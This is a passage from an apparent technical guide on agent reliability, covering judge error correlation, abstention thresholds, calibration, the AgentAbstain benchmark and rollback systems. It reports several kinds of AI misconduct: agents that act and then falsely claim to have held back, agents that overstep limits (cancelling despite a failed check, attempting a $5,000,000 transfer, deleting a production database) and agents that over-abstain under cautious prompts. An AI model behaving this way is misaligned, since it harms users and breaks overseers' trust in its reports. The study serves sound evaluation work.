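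Critics from different companies can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6.

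The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on three other sets of questions, including one on which its majority was right 93% of the time.

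*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Models judged whether a research report or a coding agent's run met a specific written requirement. Among three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between sets of errors was only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding. The judges also erred in different directions. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked a missing step.

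Judges' errors can be correlated even when their overlap is low, because accurate judges make few errors and would rarely make the same ones by chance. If overlap means the errors that two judges share as a fraction of all the errors that either makes, independent judges with the same accuracy would overlap by only about 4% on research and 7% on coding. The measured overlap is roughly three to four times as high.

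On the same reading, when one of these judges is wrong, another is also wrong about three times in ten, compared with about one in ten if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation a little above 0.2. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the two studies disagree less than their headline results imply. A second frontier judge would expose most of the first one's mistakes, but an operator who multiplied their error rates would greatly underestimate how often both are wrong.

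Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less. Peng and colleagues found that the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated verdicts rose up to about three to five votes and then levelled off. Repetition averages out a judge's random variation but leaves its consistent mistakes in place.

### Measuring the correlation

An operator can estimate ρ from logs. Han's method starts with wrong answers from the operator's own agent, because the findings of Jin and Zhou's teams imply that a critic may do much better on other models' errors. The operator then has the critic judge each wrong answer twice, in separate calls. If m₁ is the share of all verdicts that accept and m₂ is the share of answers accepted both times:

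ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)]

Suppose the critic judges 1,000 wrong refund decisions twice and accepts 153 of them both times, 294 once and 553 never. The 600 acceptances in 2,000 verdicts give an m₁ of 0.30, and the 153 double acceptances in 1,000 decisions give an m₂ of 0.153. The numerator is 0.153 − 0.09 = 0.063, the denominator is 0.21, and ρ is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, the critic would accept about 90 decisions twice. Repeating this with correct decisions shows whether false rejections cluster too.

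Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate ρ, but estimating the ceiling on reliability takes many more. Han simulated one critic that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. The ceiling is 91% for the first critic and 100% for the second. With five verdicts per answer, the two critics' records looked almost identical, and the difference became clear only with 50.

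This method doesn't work for a gate, which always returns the same verdict for the same input. An operator can instead run two different checkers on the same wrong answers and count how often both accept. Ghanem proposes a related measure of how far a checker shares the agent's blind spots, which divides the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. In the example of easy and hard cases, the critic misses 46% of the agent's errors but would miss 30% of errors spread evenly over all cases, a ratio of about 1.5.

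Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, because a critic might catch wrong amounts independently of the agent but share its misreadings of the refund policy. The operator also has to measure the ratio again whenever the agent or the critic gets a new model.

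## Deciding when to abstain

An agent may still be unsure whether to act after all its checks. VReAct abstains when its retries run out, but a retry limit doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule that does, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an unclear case instead of classifying it.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 100, and handing the case to a member of staff, who always gets it right, costs 10. If p is the probability that the shop owes the refund, paying has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). The agent should pay only when that is less than the cost of handing over:

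100(1 − p) < 10, so p > 0.9

In general, if a wrong action causes a loss of L and a handover causes a loss of h, the agent should act only when p, the probability that the action is correct, is above 1 − h/L.

The two conflicting statuses gave a 0.679 chance that the parcel was never delivered. The public tracking page raised this to 0.797 if it copied the carrier's tool half the time, and to 0.976 if it was independent. The agent should therefore pay at 0.976 and hand over at the two lower probabilities. At 0.797, paying would cost about 20 on average, twice as much as handing over.

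The same costs can be used to calculate how much another lookup is worth. At a probability of 0.679, the agent would hand over at a cost of 10. An independent page would show "in transit" 66% of the time, and the agent would then pay at an expected cost of 2.4. The other 34% of the time it would still hand over. The lookup therefore lowers the average cost from 10 to 5, so it is worth making if it costs less than 5. The half-copying page is worth nothing to this agent, because even a matching status would raise the probability only to 0.797, and the agent would still hand over.

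The agent might also be allowed to refuse the refund itself. Suppose a wrong refusal costs only 20, because the customer can appeal. Refusing then costs 20p on average, which is less than the 10 a handover costs when p is below 0.5. So the agent should refuse below 0.5, hand over between 0.5 and 0.9, and pay above 0.9. If a handover cost more than about 17, the agent should never hand over, because either paying or refusing would always be cheaper.

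Staff make mistakes too. If they get 5% of cases wrong and each mistake costs 100, a handover costs 15 on average, and the threshold for paying falls to 0.85.

### Errors and coverage

A higher threshold reduces errors but also reduces coverage, the share of cases the agent handles alone. Machine-learning researchers study this tradeoff under the name selective prediction. In the hypothetical example below, the shop receives 1,000 refund requests. The probability that it owes the refund is 0.98 for 500 of them, 0.85 for 300 and 0.65 for 200.

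| Requests the agent pays | Coverage | Wrong refunds | Total cost, handover at 10 | Total cost, handover at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Those at 0.98 | 50% | 10 (2.0%) | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Those at 0.98 and 0.85 | 80% | 55 (6.9%) | 7,500 | 9,500 |
| All | 100% | 125 (12.5%) | 12,500 | 12,500 |

If a handover costs 10, the cheapest choice is to pay only the 500 most certain requests, which matches a threshold of 0.9. If it costs 20, the cheapest choice is to pay the 800 most certain, which matches a threshold of 0.8.

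An operator who doesn't know the costs can set a target for the error rate instead. But the average error rate can hide a higher rate among borderline decisions. At 80% coverage, 6.9% of the refunds the agent pays are wrong, but among the last 300 added to reach that coverage, 15% are wrong.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that researchers developed selective prediction for single decisions. An agent makes a series of decisions, so its uncertainty accumulates, and it may be unable to undo earlier actions.

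### Conformal methods

The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, gives a guarantee even if they aren't. For the parcel it would work like this:

1. Take 99 past parcels whose true status is known.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the true status, so that a surprising outcome gets a high score.
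3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new parcel, keep every status whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the new parcel is comparable to the old ones, its true score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the system keeps the true status. The agent acts if exactly one status remains and abstains otherwise.

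Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so the system keeps any status with a probability of at least 0.3. If "not delivered" has a probability of 0.679, the other status has 0.321, so the system keeps both and the agent hands the case over. If "not delivered" has a probability of 0.797, the system keeps only that status and the agent pays. Under the cost rule, the agent would have handed over the second case too, because that rule considers the shop's costs and the 90% guarantee does not.

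The guarantee's 10% error limit also applies to all parcels together, including those the agent hands over. If the system keeps both statuses for 60% of parcels, it can't be wrong about those, so the permitted errors may all fall among the other 40%. The agent could then be wrong in a quarter of the cases it decides alone.

The assumption of comparable cases often fails during an agent's run. If the carrier's feed breaks after calibration, new parcels no longer resemble the old ones. Each step also depends on the steps before it, so one wrong lookup may lead the agent into a situation that the past cases barely cover. Even if the guarantee holds at each step, it is weaker for the whole run. If five steps are each guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time, all five are guaranteed to be right together only at least 50% of the time, because their errors may fall in different runs. An operator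 can avoid this weakening by scoring whole runs instead of steps, but still has to recalibrate whenever the model or a tool changes.

### Whether an agent's confidence is accurate

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the agent how confident it is. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools affect this stated confidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a tool that runs code. The table shows the average confidence the model stated on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

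| Question set | No tool | Tool | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

These figures are all far too high, because every answer behind them was wrong. Search made the overconfidence worse, and running code reduced it somewhat. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the trained search agent would have acted on a typical wrong answer.

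Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model gets a warning when code crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the model then wrongly treats as support. They did not test this explanation separately. They also group database queries with code because both give repeatable results. But a database that wrongly returns "delivered" produces no error message, so in this respect the shop's lookup is more like a search.

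Training can help a model state its confidence more accurately. One common method rewards a right answer by 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one by −q², where q is the stated confidence. Both rewards are zero at zero confidence, so the model can avoid any penalty by stating zero confidence instead of trying to answer correctly. The small model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3% under this reward. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. With it, accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 45.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.303.

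The gap on the two search question sets was still between 0.24 and 0.33 across three models after this training, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean much. All three models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may do better.

An operator can use logs to correct for overconfidence. If answers given with 95% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the harness can treat 95% as 60%. This doesn't help if the agent gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, because no threshold can separate them.

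### Testing the decision itself

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents abstain when they should, without asking them for a probability. It used 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the records or the tools. In one pair, the user wants the ticket saved from a boarding-pass email. The inbox holds several such emails, and only one version of the request gives the booking code.

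An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, acting on one and refusing the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent ignores the details and acts on each task with probability a, it gets both right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

About half of the pairs involve changing a record. To abstain correctly on those, the agent must not take the critical action and must tell the user that it is refusing or needs clarification. When the user only wants information, a language model judges the reply.

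Seventeen models averaged 45.7%. This table gives the two best and four others, with scores in percent.

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both | Both, conflicting evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 66.4 | 53.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 30.0 |
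| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 16.9 |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, are effectively tied, since each overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have done, while Opus stopped more often when it should have. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the scores no longer describe the best agents.

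Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average score of 28% and no model above 40%. Agents did best when a necessary tool was missing, averaging 67%, perhaps because they can see that the tool isn't on their list before they start.

Liu and colleagues also measured separately how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart and how readily it acts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 told them apart about equally well, but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting and Opus was almost neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro was hardly better than its predecessor, V3.2, at telling them apart, but it acted more readily. A developer can adjust how readily a model acts by changing the threshold or prompt, but a model that tells the tasks apart poorly needs better evidence or must be replaced with a better model.

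Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. The models showed little sign of this. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of the cases where acting would have changed a record and in 61.8% of the cases where the user wanted only information.

### Acting after the warning

In three of the categories, including conflicting evidence, the agent can discover the problem only from a tool result. Agents failed to abstain correctly in 37.4% of these runs. In 74% of the failures, the agent carried on after the warning had appeared in a tool result. In another 23% it never came across the warning, and in 3% it acted before the warning could appear.

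Liu and colleagues conclude that when agents fail to comply with a warning, they have usually noticed it. Some runs fit this description. In one task, the agent could cancel a trip only if a verification tool approved the traveller, and that tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway.

Other runs fit less well, because a warning can appear in a tool result without the model recognising it. In a conflicting-evidence task, a location log placed a person at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models that Liu and colleagues examined flagged this as impossible, and some suggested the person was probably travelling. The benchmark counts these runs as proceeding after the warning. But 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car, so the models' explanation may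 have been reasonable.

Some failures are especially misleading. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained, it carried out the action or delivered the answer and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved changing a record. In the refund case, the agent would pay the customer and then write that it had withheld payment because the records conflict, so anyone who read only the message would think the shop still had the money.

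More often, in 17.8% of runs, the agent did nothing harmful but didn't explain why it had stopped. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user can't tell what to do next.

A harmless outcome can also be due to luck. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account without asking for confirmation. The transfers failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

### Resolving a conflict or reporting it

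AgentAbstain counts an agent as wrong if it silently chooses between conflicting sources, on the grounds that only the user can say which source to trust. This is sensible when the user remembers a meeting at 2 p.m. but the calendar lists it at 3 p.m., because the agent has no basis for preferring either source and asking the user takes little effort.

If the shop has measured how accurate its tools are and stated what mistakes cost, the refund agent has good reason to pay at 0.976, even though the database still contradicts the carrier. Asking a member of staff about every such conflict would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. A shop that adopted AgentAbstain's rule would lose the benefit of its second source.

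Even in AgentAbstain, an agent sometimes has to resolve a contradiction. In one task, a record's status was "disputed", but another field showed that it was not disputed. The agent was meant to infer that someone had settled an earlier dispute. Nine of eleven models completed the task, and Liu and colleagues count the other two as wrongly abstaining. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an agent should report a conflict or resolve it. When three outside annotators reviewed 40 of the pairs, they disagreed about only one, which involved conflicting evidence.

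*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) gives agents more room to resolve uncertainty. An in-car assistant with 58 tools receives incomplete or ambiguous requests from a simulated driver. According to *TRACE* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, the assistant should ask the driver about an ambiguity only when it can't settle it itself. Other tasks remove a tool, a parameter or a result, and the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants.

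Kirmayr and colleagues reported in January 2026 that even leading reasoning models consistently passed fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks, because they acted too early. When information was missing, the models often made something up to satisfy the driver. *Policy as Code* (2026) explains that a task counts as consistently passed only if the agent passes it in all three attempts. An agent that succeeds four times in five would do that only 51% of the time if its attempts were independent. In a newer entry, *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a language model proposes each action and ordinary code makes the decisive checks.

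A practical rule for the shop is to let the agent resolve a conflict only when the operator has supplied the accuracies and costs, and to have it record every conflict. Recording takes almost no effort, and it lets someone check later whether the weights were right.

### Whether training rewards proceeding

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents have a compliance bias, a tendency to proceed too readily, because developers reward them for it. During training, human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks give credit for a correct final state even if the agent guessed, and companies track completion rates and the number of turns.

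If a right action earns 1 point and both a wrong action and a question earn 0, an agent has an incentive to guess, because guessing is never worse than asking. Suppose instead that a wrong action loses c points. An agent that is right with probability p then gains from acting only if p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold matches the shop's 0.9 when c is 9.

The argument has gaps. Most of the evidence from training concerns models that agree with users in conversation, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian infer the effect on actions from it. Benchmarks can also reward doing nothing. In one study they cite, an agent that gave only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench.

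One proposed checkpoint runs before each tool call and makes three checks. First, ordinary code confirms that the call has every required field. The second check queries the system's state up to five times to confirm the information the agent is relying on. A separate language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorised this particular action. If a check fails, the agent has to ask for the missing detail, make one limited attempt to verify, or hand over to a person, and the checkpoint records the reason.

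The test used 144 simulated requests in personnel management and server administration. In 120 of these, something necessary was missing, and in the other 24 the user had given clear approval. The table shows results in percent for four of the seven models.

| Model | Unsafe requests stopped: no policy | Prompt only | Checkpoint | Approved requests completed: no policy | Prompt only | Checkpoint |
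|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 4.2 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 63.3 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

With a cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved requests. With the checkpoint, it completed 22. However, unlike the prompt-only condition, the checkpoint condition also included a sentence telling the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That sentence may account for much of the improvement.

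The sample is also less varied than 144 requests would suggest. It consists of 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the 24 approved requests probably come from only four originals. The "no policy" prompt was not neutral, because it told agents to work efficiently and not to delay. Despite that instruction, Opus 4.6 failed to complete most of the approved requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this as the opposite form of compliance bias, but rewards for proceeding don't easily explain it.

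The checkpoint would not protect the shop from a false status, because repeated queries to the same database can't expose one. Its authorisation test wouldn't help either, because the customer asked for the refund. The shop would need another rule for when to authorise payment on its own behalf.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Liu and colleagues measured the downsides of caution by adding instructions to the prompt in both tasks of each pair. The stronger version told agents to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't or if tool results contradicted it.

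| Model | Both tasks right, original prompt | Both tasks right, strong prompt | Wrongly abstained, original prompt | Wrongly abstained, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 40.7% |

The prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash above 59.5%, the best score in the main test, so that score is not a fixed limit for these models. However, the researchers wrote the prompt knowing the benchmark's categories, and a milder sentence that any operator might write helped less. Even the milder sentence lowered the score of Opus, which was already cautious.

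Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention, far more than most shops would see. The strong prompt made Opus abstain wrongly on an additional 21.9% of the tasks it should have done, at a cost to the shop of 10 each. It also made Opus abstain correctly on an additional 13.9% of the tasks it should have stopped, saving 90 each by replacing a mistake costing 100 with a handover costing 10. By this rough estimate, the prompt saves the shop money only if more than about 15% of tasks call for abstention. For Gemini 3 Flash, the break-even point is about 2%. Both estimates are too low because they treat every earlier failure to abstain as a costly mistake, when in some of those runs the agent had merely stopped without explaining why.

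## Undoing actions and recovering after an error

When an agent pays a refund but should have abstained, its context (the conversation and tool results that the model reads) contains a wrong conclusion, and the customer has money that the shop didn't owe. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats these as separate problems. The harness can always restore the context by deleting everything after a chosen step, but this doesn't recover the money.

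Even the context is harder to restore if the agent keeps a lasting memory. If it saved a note that order 4417 never arrived, deleting the conversation leaves the note in place, and the agent may act on it in a later session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have studied how agents accumulate and retrieve such records more than how they recover from bad ones.

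### Which actions can be undone

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Repeating the action does no harm | Querying a database |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | A second action makes the outcome acceptable but can't erase the first | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
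| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues also assume, wrongly, that idempotent actions change nothing outside the agent and so never need undoing. Setting an order's status to "refunded" twice has the same effect as setting it once, but a mistaken "refunded" still needs correcting. An operator should therefore record separately whether an action is safe to repeat and whether it changes anything outside the agent.

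They conclude that how hard a mistake is to undo depends on the tools, and that a better model can't make it easier once the agent has acted. This follows from their definitions, so it needed no experiment. It is useful because the shop can make its agent's mistakes easier to undo by changing the refund tool, for example by making it wait an hour before sending the money.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, whoever is undoing the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

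The last condition explains why nobody can undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop may be able to delete the message and restore every record from a backup, but the stranger still knows the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

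In a draft classification of 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers, 203 fell outside the mildest class, including 115 in the most severe. These labels may be too mild. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and chose a more severe class for 67.

The protocol's own labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", are a poor substitute because they don't show who can undo an action, what that would take or how long it remains possible. Translating them into the five classes produced a different class from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools.

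### Holding changes back until a check has passed

It is easier to undo a change that hasn't yet reached the outside world. Databases use transactions for this, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Tether does something similar for each command, and a harness can do it for a whole task:

1. **Checkpoint.** It records the current state of the files and the agent's context.
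2. **Stage.** It lets the agent edit a private copy of the files, and holds outgoing messages and payments in a queue.
3. **Check.** It examines the proposed changes together.
4. **Commit or restore.** If they pass, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind. Like Tether, the system tracks where data came from, so it can stop an agent from posting a summary of a log that contained a secret key, even if the key no longer appears verbatim in the summary.

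In 45 test workflows, an unprotected agent broke the policy every time, and Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to detect, so its perfect score probably overstates its performance elsewhere. When the researchers approved every request, the 45 workflows needed 45 approvals, and the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

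They tested rollback separately in 15 trials that used scripted failures and no language model. They compared it with commands from Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time including the failed step and a check | Median differences left behind | Trials where work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
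| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left new files behind because they restore only files that Git already tracks. Adding a clean-up command removed most of these files, but the method still failed when the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's whole recovery sequence took longer than Git's because Cordon does more bookkeeping before an error occurs.

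The 4.17 milliseconds is the time needed to discard changes that Cordon had kept private, so it doesn't measure how quickly a shop could recover a payment. Once Cordon releases a payment, it can only keep a record for later compensation. Staging also doesn't suit every task. For example, if the agent needs a confirmation number from the payment service before it can continue, the harness has to release the payment first.

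### Compensating in reverse order

A saga handles tasks whose steps must take effect one at a time. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the method in 1987 for long-running database operations. Each step T comes with a compensating action C. If the task fails after step j, the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the shop's agent reserves a replacement item, books a courier to collect it, and then finds that the customer's address is invalid. It should cancel the courier before releasing the item. Otherwise, another customer could buy the item while the courier was still on the way to collect it. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm works through the actions from oldest to newest, which could cause this kind of problem when later actions depend on earlier ones.

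SagaLLM applies compensation to plans involving several agents. STRATUS is a 2025 system whose agents repair faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, STRATUS undoes it before trying another.

Compensation can also change when an agent should act. In the earlier cost example, a wrong refund cost 100 and a handover cost 10, so the agent paid only when it was at least 90% sure. Suppose the shop can try to charge the customer again, which costs 5 and works 80% of the time. A wrong refund then costs 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25 on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − 10/25 = 0.6. The agent previously handed over at a probability of 0.679, but now it should pay.

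That calculation holds only if the shop discovers every wrong refund. If it discovers only half of them, the average loss is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 100 = 62.5. The threshold rises to 0.84, and the agent should hand over again.

### How far back to go

Zhai and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about cost, the best place to resume is just before the first action that conflicts with the corrected goal. Resuming from a later point leaves the conflict in place, and going back further discards good work.

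This rule was designed for users who change their minds partway through a task, and it needs adjusting for wrong tool results. It searches only for compensable and irreversible actions, so it would skip a lookup that falsely returned "in transit" and stop just before the refund. The false result would still be in the agent's context, and the agent would probably issue the refund again. To prevent this, the harness has to restore the context to a point before the false result.

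*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a stuck agent choose which earlier checkpoint to return to. The system saves a checkpoint of the context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent goes back, the system restores the context and files together, then adds the agent's note about what it has learned to the restored context.

In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it was meant to preserve. It repaired the library, then ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting that overwrote the damaged files. An agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate them exactly. Restarting from the beginning recovered the files but lost the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the cataloguing program ran, kept the repairs and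 finished the task.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they developed for the study. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers also tested the system with each part removed in turn.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
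| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent no longer knew about changes that were still in the files. Leaving out the note also hurt performance, since the agent could make the same mistake again.

Zhuang and colleagues tested recovery more directly by continuing each of 50 failed runs from the same state, both with and without AgentRewind. Agents completed 30% of the runs with it and 8% without it.

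MettleBench suits rewinding because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a broader set of command-line tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench also reports the first unmet requirement each time the agent submits its work, so the agent has good reason to suspect a mistake. A shop's agent that has paid the wrong customer may get no such signal. AgentRewind could not recover the payment anyway, because it restores only the files in the agent's workspace.

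### When recovery makes things worse

Trying to recover can also disrupt a run that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (*When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, 2026) measured both effects with Qwen3-14B, a small model, on simulated household tasks. About a quarter of the way through each task, they either kept the agent's current observation or replaced it with one from two actions earlier. They then continued the run twice from the same state, once with a fresh look at the environment and once without.

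They called it a rescue if the fresh look turned failure into success, and a harm if it did the opposite.

| Observation | Tasks | Rescues | Harms | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Out of date | 106 | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Both overall changes could be due to chance, and in a second group of 100 tasks the changes were 0 and +4 points. But the rescues and harms show that an average can hide many effects in both directions. Based on the table, giving every run a fresh look would raise overall success only if more than about 36% of runs contained an out-of-date observation.

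On another 67 tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared a fresh look with replanning, in which the agent reconsiders its next steps using only the information it already has. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Recovery method | Correct observation, immediate recovery | Out-of-date observation, recovery four actions later |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh look | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Fresh look, result hidden from the agent | −6.0 | +10.4 |
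| Replanning | −14.9 | +1.5 |

A fresh look did better than replanning in both situations, which fits Tao and Yin's finding that new evidence matters more than an instruction to review. But eight of the ten runs it rescued were also rescued when the agent couldn't see the result, possibly because the researchers had falsified only one observation. After four more actions, the agent probably already had the information it needed, and the interruption alone may have made it change course.

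Xiao and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to decide when to take a fresh look. It estimates the chance of success without one, p₀, and with one, p₁, and uses these to calculate two scores:

rescue score = (1 − p₀)p₁

harm score = p₀(1 − p₁)

The model takes a fresh look only if the rescue score is at least twice the harm score, the estimated chance that an observation was wrong is high, and the estimated chance of failure meets a minimum. For example, suppose a fresh look is expected to raise the chance of success from p₀ = 0.7 to p₁ = 0.8. The rescue score is 0.24 and the harm score is 0.14, so the model leaves the run alone because the rescue score is less than twice the harm score.

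Across 300 runs of 75 new tasks, this raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It never intervened in the 75 runs with correct observations. A simpler rule that intervened about as often but checked only for suspicious observations reached 72.3%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the runs contained a planted fault, so the gain would be smaller where faults are rare.

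### How an undo can fail

Every kind of recovery is harder when an error is discovered late. The agent may have taken more actions based on the mistake, a cancellation period may have expired, or a customer may have spent the money. Compensation can also fail, for example if the customer's card has expired when the shop tries to charge it. The saga is then only partly undone, and the harness has to record which steps still need to be undone and alert a person.

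Other people and agents may also have changed the same records in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having someone else edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the merging program left them for someone to resolve.

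Such damage can be hard to detect. In a related test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the new row, but a check against the database's original state would still have passed. A safer undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent's action.

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause a second payment. If the harness returns the agent to a point before it issued a refund, the agent no longer has a record of the refund and may issue it again. One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to the request so the payment service can recognise a repeat. The harness has to keep the key outside the restored state, because a new key would make the second refund look like a new request.

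After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a payment unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. ACRFence, another system that Waghmare and Sufi describe, records irreversible actions to restrict what an agent can retry after a restore.

### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

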